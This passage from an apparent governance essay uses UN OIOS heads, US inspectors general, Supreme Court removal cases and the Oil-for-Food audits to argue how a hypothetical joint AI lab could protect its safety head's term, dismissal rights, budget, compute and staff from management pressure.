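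Ndiaye's case is better documented. Her five-year term was due to end on 24 October 2024. On 13 September 2024 the Assembly approved an "exceptional extension" of two years "notwithstanding resolution 48/218 B", as the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-ninth session* (2025) records. In August 2026, OIOS's *Leadership* page still listed her and described the post as having a non-renewable five-year term, without mentioning the extension.

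Guterres made the proposal and explained it in a note to the Assembly that August, published in Russian as *Продление срока назначения заместителя Генерального секретаря по службам внутреннего надзора* (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly reviews OIOS every five years and was due to do so in its 2024–25 session. Before that, Ndiaye had commissioned outside assessments of the office's three functions (audit, inspection and evaluation, and investigation). The Assembly had accepted advice to carry out the assessments one after another instead of together, so the final report could not be ready by the end of 2024. Guterres wanted Ndiaye to stay and carry out the recommendations. He also praised her leadership, citing better coverage of the UN's most serious risks and the office's handling of an unprecedented rise in reports of misconduct.

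Continuity is a respectable reason, but there was no emergency. The advice that caused the delay dated from the Assembly's 2020–21 session, which left plenty of time to find a successor. A new head could also have carried out the recommendations, perhaps more freely than the person whose management the assessors had just examined.

The more serious problem is that the Secretary-General asked for the extension. A single term is supposed to leave the head with nothing to gain from the Secretary-General, who in this case assessed the head's work, approved of it and proposed two more years. There is no evidence that Ndiaye softened a finding to get them. But every later head knows that an extension is possible and that the Secretary-General, whose administration OIOS audits, has to request it.

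The Assembly seems to have reconsidered. In April 2025, seven months after approving the exception, it adopted resolution 79/282, published as *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025), which restated the five-year non-renewable term. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to "continue to ensure" that resolution 48/218 B is fully implemented "in future appointments", so it did not affect Ndiaye's extension. The Fifth Committee had approved the text without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*, so no government was prepared to defend extensions as a general practice, or at least none thought the issue worth a vote.

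The search for a successor followed the old rule. The vacancy notice, reproduced in *OIOS* by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, offered one fixed, non-renewable five-year term and set a deadline of 28 July 2026. The Assembly will next review OIOS in its 2029–30 session. A head who started in late 2026 would then be about three years into the job, so the timing that justified the 2024 extension should not recur.

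Ndiaye's extension was lawful, because the Assembly made the rule and can make exceptions to it. The rule stops a Secretary-General from extending a term alone, but not with the Assembly's agreement. If the lab's founding states want a firmer limit, they could put it in the treaty, where an ordinary council vote could not change it. They would also need to say who runs the safety authority if the search for a successor takes too long. Letting the old head stay until a new one arrives gives management a reason to delay the search whenever it likes the old head.

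### The next job

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), a body of inspectors that reviews the whole UN system, recommended in *Oversight Lacunae in the United Nations System* (2006) that heads of internal oversight serve a single term of five to seven years, with no expectation of further employment in the same organisation. In its 2020 review of UN investigation offices, the JIU kept the five-to-seven-year range, said the term should preferably be non-renewable, and again called for a restriction on later employment in the same organisation.

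The five-year term at OIOS fits the JIU's advice, and Ndiaye's seven years also fall within the recommended range. A seven-year term fixed at the start would have satisfied the JIU. A five-year term with a discretionary two-year extension allows the same length of service, but it gives the head an incentive to please management during the first five years, because management has the power to propose the extension.

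OIOS's founding rules only partly follow the JIU on employment. They bar the head from serving a second term but do not stop the Secretary-General from giving a former head another UN post. In year four, a safety head who hopes to run one of the lab's research divisions in year six has much the same incentive as the auditors in the training-ground experiment.

Even the JIU's restriction applies only to the same organisation, so a departing head of OIOS could still join another UN agency, whose chief may well know the Secretary-General. The lab's safety head could go to a member state's government or a private AI company. A council member might hint at a government job, and a company job might depend on a reference from the director-general. A ban on all such jobs would be hard to enforce and would put off good candidates unless the lab paid them for the time out. Choosing people near the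 end of their careers avoids much of this, but it rules out younger specialists who may understand the newest models better.

### The last year

A head with a known leaving date also loses influence as the date approaches. Managers who dislike a recommendation can agree to study it and wait for the successor. If they can delay a response for six months, the successor will have to deal with anything the head finds in the last tenth of a five-year term. In the lab, a director-general who knows the safety head leaves in June can schedule a difficult training run for July.

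On the other hand, people can become bolder in their final months, when a threat of dismissal means little. When Ahlenius stepped down in July 2010, she left a 50-page end-of-term memo attacking the leadership of Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, according to Devex's *Canadian Auditor is New Chief of UN Watchdog Office*. Part of their dispute concerned control over the staffing of her office. But she would not be there to follow up on the memo, and Ban was responsible for nominating her successor. The Assembly approved his nominee, Lapointe, twelve days after Ahlenius left.

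The lab could keep some of that boldness and make it more useful by requiring a closing report six months before the end of the term, while the head can still answer the council's questions. It could also appoint the successor by then, so that management gains less by waiting. But the overlap gives the director-general two safety heads to talk to, and the newer one will probably be more eager to get along.

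### Measuring whether a term protects anyone

Economists have compared central bank governors' legal terms with the time they actually serve. Governments often want low interest rates before an election, and may want to replace a governor who resists. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term, appointment and dismissal, and the limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often each country changed its governor.

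Greater legal independence for the central bank was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of governors was a better predictor of inflation, and countries that replaced governors often tended to have higher inflation. Argentina changed its governor almost once a year on average, regardless of the term set by law. High inflation may also cause some of the turnover, since a government may respond to it by dismissing the governor and blaming the bank. Cukierman and colleagues also pointed out that low turnover does not prove independence, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades.

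For OIOS, comparing each head's promised and actual term, as in the table above, is more useful than counting changes of head. Four of the six terms ran as promised, and the two that did not are the most recent. The office changed heads five times in the 32 years to October 2026, or about 0.16 times a year, compared with 0.2 if every head had served exactly five years and been replaced immediately. Mendoza's early departure raises the rate and Ndiaye's extension lowers it, so their effects partly cancel out.

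In *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995), Cukierman and Webb later proposed a sharper measure. They counted how often a governor lost the job within six months of a change of government, when a new leader would be most likely to install a friend. The UN changed its Secretary-General in January of 1997, 2007 and 2017. The heads of oversight on those dates, Paschke, Ahlenius and Mendoza, each stayed for more than two years afterwards. Three cases are not many, but they are mildly encouraging, because a new Secretary-General who was free to replace the head of oversight might well have wanted to.

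The next handover, in January 2027, will be harder to interpret. Ndiaye's extended term ran out about two months earlier, so a successor who took office in the first half of 2027 would look like a political replacement on this measure, even though the timing resulted from the 2024 extension.

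## Limits on dismissal and how far they hold

A fixed term protects the safety head only if nobody can easily end it early. Suppose the director-general of the invented lab responds to the February finding by dismissing the safety head and appointing an acting replacement, who approves the March run on time. The founding agreement might forbid this, but the director-general may do it anyway if a court would take a year to rule and would then award only money.

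### Five levels of protection

| Protection | Example | What the person dismissing must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bank chief risk officers under the Federal Reserve's rule | Nothing |
| Notice to another body | US inspectors general from 2008 | Tell Congress 30 days ahead, with reasons that could be very brief |
| Notice with detailed reasons | US inspectors general since 2022 | Give Congress case-specific reasons 30 days ahead |
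| Consent of another body | Heads of risk at EU banks | Get approval from the board's supervisory side |
| Cause, with review by a court | Governors of the Federal Reserve | Have a serious reason, let the governor answer it, and defend it in court |

A notice rule only delays a dismissal and makes it more embarrassing, whereas a consent rule allows the other body to refuse it. Under Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. A 2024 amendment extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The directors may still approve a removal for any reason, and a chief executive can avoid asking them by making the job unpleasant until the head of risk resigns.

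The governors of the US Postal Service, who number nine when the board is full, appoint its inspector general (IG) for seven years. They can remove the IG only for cause, and only if at least seven of them agree in writing. The head of the UN's oversight office is similarly protected by requirements for both cause and consent. At the Postal Service, seven governors must still agree even when seats are empty. In 2017 the board had no governors, so it could not have dismissed or appointed an IG.

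A for-cause rule gives weak protection if it defines cause broadly. "Inefficiency", a traditional ground in US law, could describe any safety head who refuses a run that the director-general considers safe. The order in the table is approximate. A consent rule protects the safety head from the director-general, but not from a council that also wants the run. A for-cause rule can protect the head from both if a court enforces it quickly.

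### How Congress tightened the rule for inspectors general

US inspectors general (IGs) are a good test of the notice rules because presidents have dismissed them both before and after Congress tightened the law. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, a president could remove an IG at any time but had to give both houses of Congress the reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020) explains that the act did not require advance notice.

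On his first day in office in 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general (IGs). Members of both parties objected, and he later renominated five of the IGs. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, said the renominations eased his concerns, but he thought the removals had made IGs look like political appointees who leave with each administration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), later presidents left IGs in place when they took office, until 2025. During those 44 years, custom protected IGs from removal by a new president more than the law did.

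Congress added the 30-day notice period in 2008. Barack Obama removed one IG under this rule in 2009, and Donald Trump removed two in 2020. Both presidents gave Congress little explanation beyond saying they had lost confidence in the IG. In one two-month period of 2020, Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting IGs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021). One of them, Steve Linick at the State Department, was investigating alleged misconduct by the Secretary of State. A president could also keep an IG from working during the 30 days by putting them on leave.

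In 2022 Congress tried to close these gaps. The president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an IG. In most cases the president must also give 15 days' notice before placing an IG on leave. The president cannot place an IG on leave during the 30 days before a removal without finding that the IG poses a threat. When an IG leaves, the deputy takes over, unless the president gives notice and chooses someone else who already works in an IG's office. The acting IG must tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on.

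In 2024, Joe Biden became the first president to remove an IG under the new rule. Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, was the subject of a misconduct investigation, and Biden gave Congress more detail about it than earlier presidents had given in such notices. Senator Chuck Grassley still called the explanation inadequate. The removal went ahead because the law requires detailed reasons but does not let Congress reject them.

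### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 IGs without notifying Congress beforehand. The White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence email, citing "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Mike Ware, who chaired the IGs' council and was among those dismissed, replied the same day that the email was not legally sufficient.

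Some of the dismissed IGs had been looking into companies owned by Elon Musk, then an ally of the president. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* points out that the Pentagon's IG, Robert Storch, had recently opened a review of how SpaceX reported security matters. Because Trump dismissed 17 IGs at once, it is hard to show that any one investigation was the reason. The later dismissal of Paul Martin, the IG for the US Agency for International Development, looks more like retaliation. Trump dismissed him in February without giving a reason, after his office reported on the possible consequences of dismantling the agency.

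Eight of the IGs sued on 12 February. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to declare the dismissals ineffective, to stop the government from obstructing their work and to award back pay. Two days later they asked for an emergency order, which she refused the same day. She heard the full argument on 27 March and ruled on 24 September, eight months after the emails.

Reyes thought it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by giving neither notice nor reasons. But Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that she refused to reinstate the IGs. They had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. Nobody disputed that the president could remove an IG. If she reinstated them, he could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later, so on this view they had lost at most a month in office.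 At the March hearing, she had also pointed out that he could put them on leave during that month.

This reasoning is weaker if the notice period also exists for Congress's benefit. The 30 days give Congress time to object, ask what the IG was investigating and arrange an orderly handover. Congress lost that time, and a second dismissal with proper notice would have restored it. Reyes considered the missing notice a breach of a statute rather than a "structural breach" serious enough to justify an order.

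She then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided another dismissal dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter*. After the Court ruled in June 2026, the two sides reported back, and on 20 July she told them how to prepare their requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Eighteen months after the emails, the IGs still did not know whether they would receive back pay.

### The replacements and their output

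Many lawyers had expected the 2022 act to restrain the president mainly through its limits on replacements. Shortly after the dismissals, Jack Goldsmith wrote in Lawfare that the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional but the limits on replacements were valid. He called these limits the law's "real bite" and predicted that they would make it hard, though not impossible, to put loyalists in charge. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, also described them as the most important change.

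These limits apply only to acting IGs. A president whose party controls the Senate can nominate someone from outside the IGs' offices as a permanent replacement. Between March and May 2025, Trump nominated new IGs for four of the eight plaintiffs' agencies. By the time Reyes ruled, the Senate had confirmed one of them, Cheryl Mason, at the Department of Veterans Affairs. She had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, whose work she now reviews. Trump also replaced the acting heads of three IG offices with other IG employees, as the law allows. One of those replaced, René Rocque, had complained to Congress about the Education Department.

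A replacement inspector general does not always do what the president wants, as Platte Moring's report on munitions shortages showed. But the law required that report, and inspectors general choose most of their other subjects themselves.

Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, found that cabinet departments' IG offices issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to March 2026) than the average for the same months in 2020 to 2024. The 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of that half-year and could explain much of the fall. However, some IG offices keep working during a shutdown, and Katz and Alms also describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages. Their figures cannot separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the shutdown, and do not measure whether the remaining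 audits avoided difficult subjects.

Dismissals may also affect people who keep their jobs. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) cites a recent survey in which 22.5 per cent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72 per cent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The surveys worded the question differently and covered employees in general, most of whom do not work for an IG, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In terms of the earlier decision rule, these employees expect a higher q, the chance of punishment for candour, even though they have kept their jobs.

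### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Members of Congress have often proposed giving IGs for-cause protection. The Supreme Court made this harder on 29 June 2026, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The president could remove the commission's five members, who serve seven-year terms, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds.

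In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and must be able to dismiss those officials at will to keep them accountable. The majority overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit. It also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a rule requiring the Senate's approval before a president could remove a postmaster.

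For officials who exercise the president's power, these decisions rule out the two strongest protections in the table. Notice with reasons may be the most Congress can require, and the government argues in the IGs' lawsuit that even this requirement is unconstitutional. The majority in *Slaughter* did not decide whether it is.

It also did not say whether Congress could give IGs for-cause protection. IGs have a better argument for it than the commissioners, who made binding rules, judged cases and sued companies on behalf of the United States. IGs mostly audit other officials and make recommendations, which the agency can reject. But they also investigate private contractors, and some can carry firearms and make arrests, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A court could easily classify such work as executive.

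An IG's rank could also affect whether limits on dismissal hold. US law distinguishes principal officers, whom only the president supervises, from inferior officers, who work under a principal officer. In older cases, the Court allowed Congress to limit the removal of some inferior officers, especially those appointed by a department head. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the new decision may have cast doubt on those cases without addressing them. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is better read as applying only to principal officers, but points out that the majority wrote more broadly of "subordinates".

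If Bednar's reading prevails, IGs appointed by agency heads might be eligible for stronger protection than those appointed by the president. That would be odd, because agency heads' appointees start with less independence. This protection would also be weaker than it seems, because the president can now dismiss most agency heads at will and replace them with people willing to argue that cause exists. The Postal Service IG's for-cause protection probably has the same weakness, because the governors who enforce it are themselves protected by a for-cause rule that *Slaughter* has put in doubt.

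Lower courts have begun to rule on the dismissal of less senior officials. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) concerns Maurene Comey, who had been a federal prosecutor for almost ten years. The government dismissed her in July 2025 in an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. She alleges that it did so because her father, a former FBI director, is an opponent of Trump. By law, the government needed a cause related to the efficiency of the service and had to give her notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026 Judge Furman ruled that such dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

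If higher courts agree with Furman, an IG's staff could have firmer legal protection than the IG. Staff who are hard to dismiss can keep records and brief Congress after the IG has gone. But a new IG can still assign them to other work.

A joint lab would not belong to any country's executive branch, so the founding states could choose any limit on dismissal. The justices' argument about accountability still matters, because a safety head whom nobody can remove could block every training run out of poor judgement or personal ambition, and the member states would have no way to correct this.

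### Why a Federal Reserve governor kept her post

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached a different result for Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 another official accused Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump publicly called for her resignation and then announced he had dismissed her. A district court blocked the dismissal 15 days later, on 9 September, and she carried on working.

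In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left that order in place. They distinguished the Federal Reserve from the trade commission because they saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to a national bank that the first Congress created outside the president's control in 1791. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have this exemption. Even Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

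The government also argued the cases differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). In Cook's case, it accepted that the limit on removing governors was constitutional and claimed that the president had met it. It said that no court could review his judgement of what counted as cause, and that cause could include any concern about a governor's conduct or competence. Cook wanted a narrow list of grounds. The majority rejected both positions and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

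The majority was concerned with how the threat of dismissal would affect sitting governors. If any alleged misstep could justify a dismissal, a governor would consider that risk when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The same fear of punishment keeps the safety head quiet in the decision rule. The justices also asked whether the stated cause really shows that someone is unfit, or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. That test would be useful for the lab, where a director-general could search an unwelcome safety head's past for an unrelated offence.

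Cook won on a narrower point about procedure. An official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must be told what the evidence is and have a chance to answer it before the dismissal takes effect. The exchange can be in writing and need not resemble a trial. The majority did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether the president could eventually remove her.

She may therefore still lose her post, but she has been able to vote on interest rates in the meantime because the justices held that courts can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. They had not allowed this for Slaughter, whose return to work they blocked in September 2025, or for members of two other boards. But they did let Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, stay in her post while she challenged her dismissal.

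### The dismissal of José Bustani

A joint lab would be more like an international organisation than a US agency. Such organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a dismissed official has to challenge the dismissal before a special tribunal. The best-known case is that of José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical weapons sites.

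In April 2002, about a year into Bustani's second four-year term, the United States accused him of mismanagement and asked the other member states to remove him. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent the organisation's inspectors there. The member states voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end his appointment.

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. His former employer argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its member states. In Judgment No. 2232, issued in July 2003, the tribunal disagreed and set aside the dismissal. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that member states would destroy this protection if they could end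 the term at will. It also found that the procedure had been unfair to Bustani.

The tribunal ordered the organisation to pay Bustani compensation based on his pay for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 for moral injury. It did not return him to office, so the governments that wanted him out still achieved his removal. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had by then served for about a year.

Bustani ran the organisation, so his position was closer to the director-general's than the safety head's. But his case matters for a safety head too, because the governing body dismissed him. A rule requiring that body's consent would not have helped him, since most of the states that voted for or against wanted him to go. He needed an independent tribunal that could act before the vote took effect.

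### Remedies and who can ask for them

| Official | Limit on dismissal | In office during the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight IGs | 30 days' notice with reasons | No | Law broken, no reinstatement, back pay undecided in July 2026 |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Stated causes only | Only until the Supreme Court intervened | Limit struck down |
| Lisa Cook | Cause | Yes | Stays while the case continues |
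| José Bustani | Fixed term | No | Dismissal unlawful, money awarded |

A court's remedy affects whether management breaks the rule in the first place. Let G be the director-general's gain from having the safety head out of the way, w the chance that a court finds the dismissal unlawful, and C the director-general's own loss if that happens. If the head leaves at once and can win only money, the dismissal is worthwhile for the director-general when

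G > wC.

With G = 10, w = 0.8 and C = 5, the gain of 10 far exceeds the expected loss of 4. The director-general dismisses the head despite an 80 per cent chance of losing in court. A larger award changes little, because the lab pays it and C is mostly embarrassment. If the head stays in post until the court rules, the director-general gains only by winning, so the condition becomes

(1 − w)G > wC.

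The left side falls to 2, so the dismissal is no longer worthwhile. The March date will also have passed by the time of the ruling, which reduces G further.

Late reinstatement is a poor substitute for staying in post. Bednar describes a case in which Judge William Alsup held that the government had unlawfully dismissed thousands of probationary employees but refused to reinstate them. Many had found other work, and their agencies had changed so much that some had no job to return to. A safety head reinstated after eight months, the time Reyes took to rule, would return long after the large training run had started.

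Who can sue also matters. The IG law requires notice to Congress, but Congress as a body did not sue over the missing notice. Individual senators took part in *Storch* only as friends of the court, so they could offer arguments but not seek a remedy. US courts rarely let individual members sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. The IGs could sue, but Reyes considered only what they had lost personally. If the lab's agreement required notice to the council, the agreement could also let any member state challenge a dismissal that broke the rule. Otherwise, a majority that welcomed the dismissal could ignore the breach.

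Suing also costs money. After Slaughter lost, the Supreme Court ordered her to pay the government $1,547.53 in costs. Lawyers' fees can be far higher, and a safety head without savings may prefer to settle and leave quietly. The lab could agree in advance to pay the head's reasonable legal costs.

Keeping a dismissed head in post is also risky, because some dismissals are justified. A head who has taken bribes or leaked the lab's models should not keep approving training runs while a tribunal considers the evidence. The agreement could give the tribunal a deadline of a few weeks and allow it to suspend the head in serious cases, with a deputy chosen beforehand by the council taking over. It could also bar the deputy from approving any run the suspended head had refused until the tribunal ruled, so that the director-general could not get the March run approved by accusing the head of misconduct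 in February.

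## Control of budget, staff, pay and access

A director-general who cannot dismiss the safety head may still decide how many staff the head has, what they are paid and which files they can open. If a hiring freeze in December left nobody at the invented lab to test the smaller model, the safety head would have no February finding to report, even with all the protections described so far.

### Audits that needed the audited manager's money

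From 1996 to 2003, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine while it was under sanctions. Iraq's government chose most of the buyers and suppliers and took kickbacks from them. The audit division of OIOS, the UN's oversight office, was supposed to check the UN's side of the programme.

According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005), about 40 per cent of the division's money came from contributions it negotiated with the funds and programmes it wanted to audit. If a programme would not pay, the auditors had to do less auditing or take money from their general budget, which left less for other audits.

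In August 2000 Dileep Nair, then head of OIOS, proposed assessing the risks of the whole programme. OIOS hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to help, for about $70,000, and decided to start with a division at the programme's headquarters. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, refused to approve the expense in May 2001 because he did not know how long the programme would last. That year the programme spent more than $3 million extra on new offices. The inquiry later concluded that Sevan had been asking Iraq for oil on behalf of a trading company, which made about $1.5 million from it.

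Sevan did support some audits. In 1999 he had twice pressed the UN's controller to arrange audits of the agencies working in northern Iraq, and suggested paying for them from the programme's account. But those agencies had their own managers, and a manager who pays for oversight can sincerely support it while steering it towards other people's work.

The choice of tests can matter more than the total budget. Suppose the lab's safety authority runs 20 independent tests on a model, each with a 10 per cent chance of revealing a certain fault. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A budget cut that removes three tests lowers this only to 83 per cent. But if only one test would reveal the fault, and the director-general knows which, he or she can lower the chance to zero by refusing to pay for that test.

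The Oil-for-Food programme also had very few auditors. It spent almost $16 billion in 2000, which would have required more than 160 auditors under the UN's usual ratios of auditors to spending, but OIOS had only five or six. The ratios may exaggerate the need, because one huge oil contract takes less work to audit than a thousand small purchases, but they would have to be almost thirty times too high for five or six auditors to be enough.

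An office that has to bargain with the people it audits may learn to ask only for what it expects to get. Managers rarely had to refuse a request from OIOS for more auditors. The Independent Inquiry Committee identified only one audit post that OIOS requested and did not get, at the UN commission that compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. OIOS otherwise requested one or two extra posts at a time, and the committee knew of no occasion when OIOS told the Secretary-General or the General Assembly that it was seriously short of staff.

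GAO's *United Nations* (2006) examined the whole of OIOS and found the same problem. Managers could refuse to permit or pay for an audit or investigation. They disputed 40 per cent of the $2 million OIOS had billed for completed work. Since 2001, fewer than half of the organisations it investigated had paid in full, and OIOS had no way to enforce payment.

OIOS drew on the UN's regular budget and 12 other sources, and could not move money or posts between them. It asked repeatedly over several years before it could move 11 investigators' posts from New York to Vienna. The US State Department, which agreed with most of the report, did not think having many funding sources had reduced the office's flexibility.

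The 12 other sources supplied 63 per cent of the budget for 2006–07. Three-quarters of that money was for peacekeeping, which member states pay for, so most of it did not depend on the people under review. The remainder, including the sums negotiated with managers, was about 16 per cent of the total budget. Depending on managers for even this smaller share could do great harm if it covered the programmes where they had most to hide.

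### A committee to review the budget

The inquiry proposed that the General Assembly decide the auditors' budget with advice from a new independent board. It also proposed setting staff numbers by a formula, such as a fixed number of auditors per million dollars of spending, multiplied by a risk factor. OIOS already had a ratio for peacekeeping, one auditor for every $100 million, and had won more posts there as spending grew. GAO noted that OIOS had no comparable method elsewhere and that it struggled to justify more staff.

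The Assembly created the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which began work in 2008. Its five members come from different countries and must have senior experience in finance, audit or oversight. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Criteria for Membership* bars recent senior Secretariat officials from joining. It also bars members from taking a Secretariat job for five years after they leave, a restriction that does not apply to the head of OIOS.

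The committee examines the OIOS work plan and budget and makes recommendations to the Assembly, but it does not make decisions. A United Nations meeting record shows that the Secretary-General had wanted the Assembly's existing budget committee to keep reviewing the OIOS budget because he thought this important for the integrity of the budget process. The Assembly compromised by sending the new committee's advice through the budget committee.

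A shortage of money at the UN severely tested the arrangement in 2025. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee endorsed the budget that OIOS first submitted for 2026 in *Internal oversight*. The Secretariat then set savings targets for all departments, and OIOS had to submit a smaller budget.

| Part of OIOS | Posts first proposed | Posts cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 113 | 21 | 18.6% |
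| Inspection and evaluation | 35 | 5 | 14.3% |
| Investigations | 97 | 13 | 13.4% |
| Management and support | 19 | 2 | 10.5% |
| Total | 264 | 41 | 15.5% |

These figures come from the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025), which did not object to the cuts but warned that OIOS might need more resources later and that investigators could burn out.

OIOS lost about the same proportion of posts as other departments, and there is no sign that anyone meant to punish it. But it received a record 2,051 cases in 2025, up from 1,765 in 2023, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). If cases stayed at the 2025 level, the cuts would raise cases per investigations post from 21 to 24. OIOS also expected the UN's reorganisation to produce more complaints.

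OIOS expected to complete 41 peacekeeping audits in the year from July 2026, instead of the 48 it had planned. The difference overstates the effect of the cuts, because the original plan assumed that every post would be filled, and OIOS had always completed fewer audits than it planned.

OIOS also chose to postpone some audits in the units most affected by the reorganisation so that their managers could concentrate on it. The committee cautioned that new risks could arise in those units during the change. An auditor can reasonably wait to avoid disrupting managers' work, but a safety authority that did the same would delay its checks on the lab's research teams just as they adopted new methods.

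Exempting an oversight office from general savings forces other departments to cut more. A funding formula means paying for staff in quiet years too. If the formula were based on the lab's spending, it could also set the wrong budget, because a cheap training run may be more dangerous than an expensive one. The council could instead set a minimum budget for several years and go below it only after hearing which reviews the authority would drop.

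### Money approved but not released

After a council approves a safety authority's budget, someone still has to release the money. According to a United Nations meeting summary, the UN's Department of Management apportions the budget that the General Assembly approves. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget apportions the budgets of federal agencies, and in autumn 2025 it used this power against the inspectors general.

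On 26 September 2025 the budget office told the inspectors general's (IGs') coordinating council that it would not release the council's money for the fiscal year starting in October. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reports that at least 15 IG websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline because the council ran the site that hosted them. The White House accused IGs of becoming corrupt and partisan.

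The council uses an account that does not expire at the end of the year, so the government shutdown that began in October was not the cause. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the council (CIGIE) asked Congress for only $1.85 million of its $22.5 million budget. The rest came from tuition fees and contributions by 72 IG offices. The budget office could still stop the IGs from spending the money they had pooled from their own budgets.

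Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, objected within three days. They asked for the legal basis of the decision and saw no reason why the budget office could not review the council's work while the council kept operating (Collins and Grassley, 2025). The budget office released money in November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* lists about $4.3 million to last until 30 January, out of $27.6 million in the account. A later OpenOMB record adds $3.1 million for the second quarter.

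The senators' objection probably helped, since both had influence over matters the White House cared about and Collins chaired the committee that writes spending bills. But the council then had to operate on a few months' funding at a time while the budget office was still reviewing it. The bill to abolish the council would transfer its work to that office. American Oversight noted in September 2026 that the full House had not scheduled a vote.

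Even a short budget freeze can stop a safety authority from testing in time. If the lab's finance department held back the authority's money from the end of January, the authority could not run its February tests. The director-general could release the money six weeks later, after the large run had started, and call the delay an accounting problem.

The council could prevent this by paying the authority directly, a year in advance, into an account that only the safety head controls. Rosa DeLauro, a House Democrat, similarly called for exempting the IGs' funding from the budget office's control, according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. The drawbacks are that unspent money sits idle and nobody in the finance department questions a wasteful purchase. The lab would need an outside auditor to check the authority's spending afterwards.

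In an AI lab, the authority needs computing time to test models as well as money, and the director-general's staff schedule the machines. The council could reserve a fixed share of computing time for the authority. To limit waste, research teams could use its idle machines if they returned them within a day.

### Choosing the authority's staff

The head of a safety authority also needs staff whom management did not choose. The rules at OIOS seemed to provide for this. The United Nations' *Personnel Arrangements for the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1995) let the head appoint staff up to D-2, the highest grade of director, with advice from a panel. The head nominated the panel's chair, the office's staff nominated the second member, and the third came from the Department of Administration and Management.

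The rules also limited new employees' contracts to service in OIOS and treated them as outside candidates if they applied for jobs elsewhere in the Secretariat. This reduced the temptation to please a future employer, which was seen among auditors in the experiment on management training grounds, but it also made a career in OIOS less attractive.

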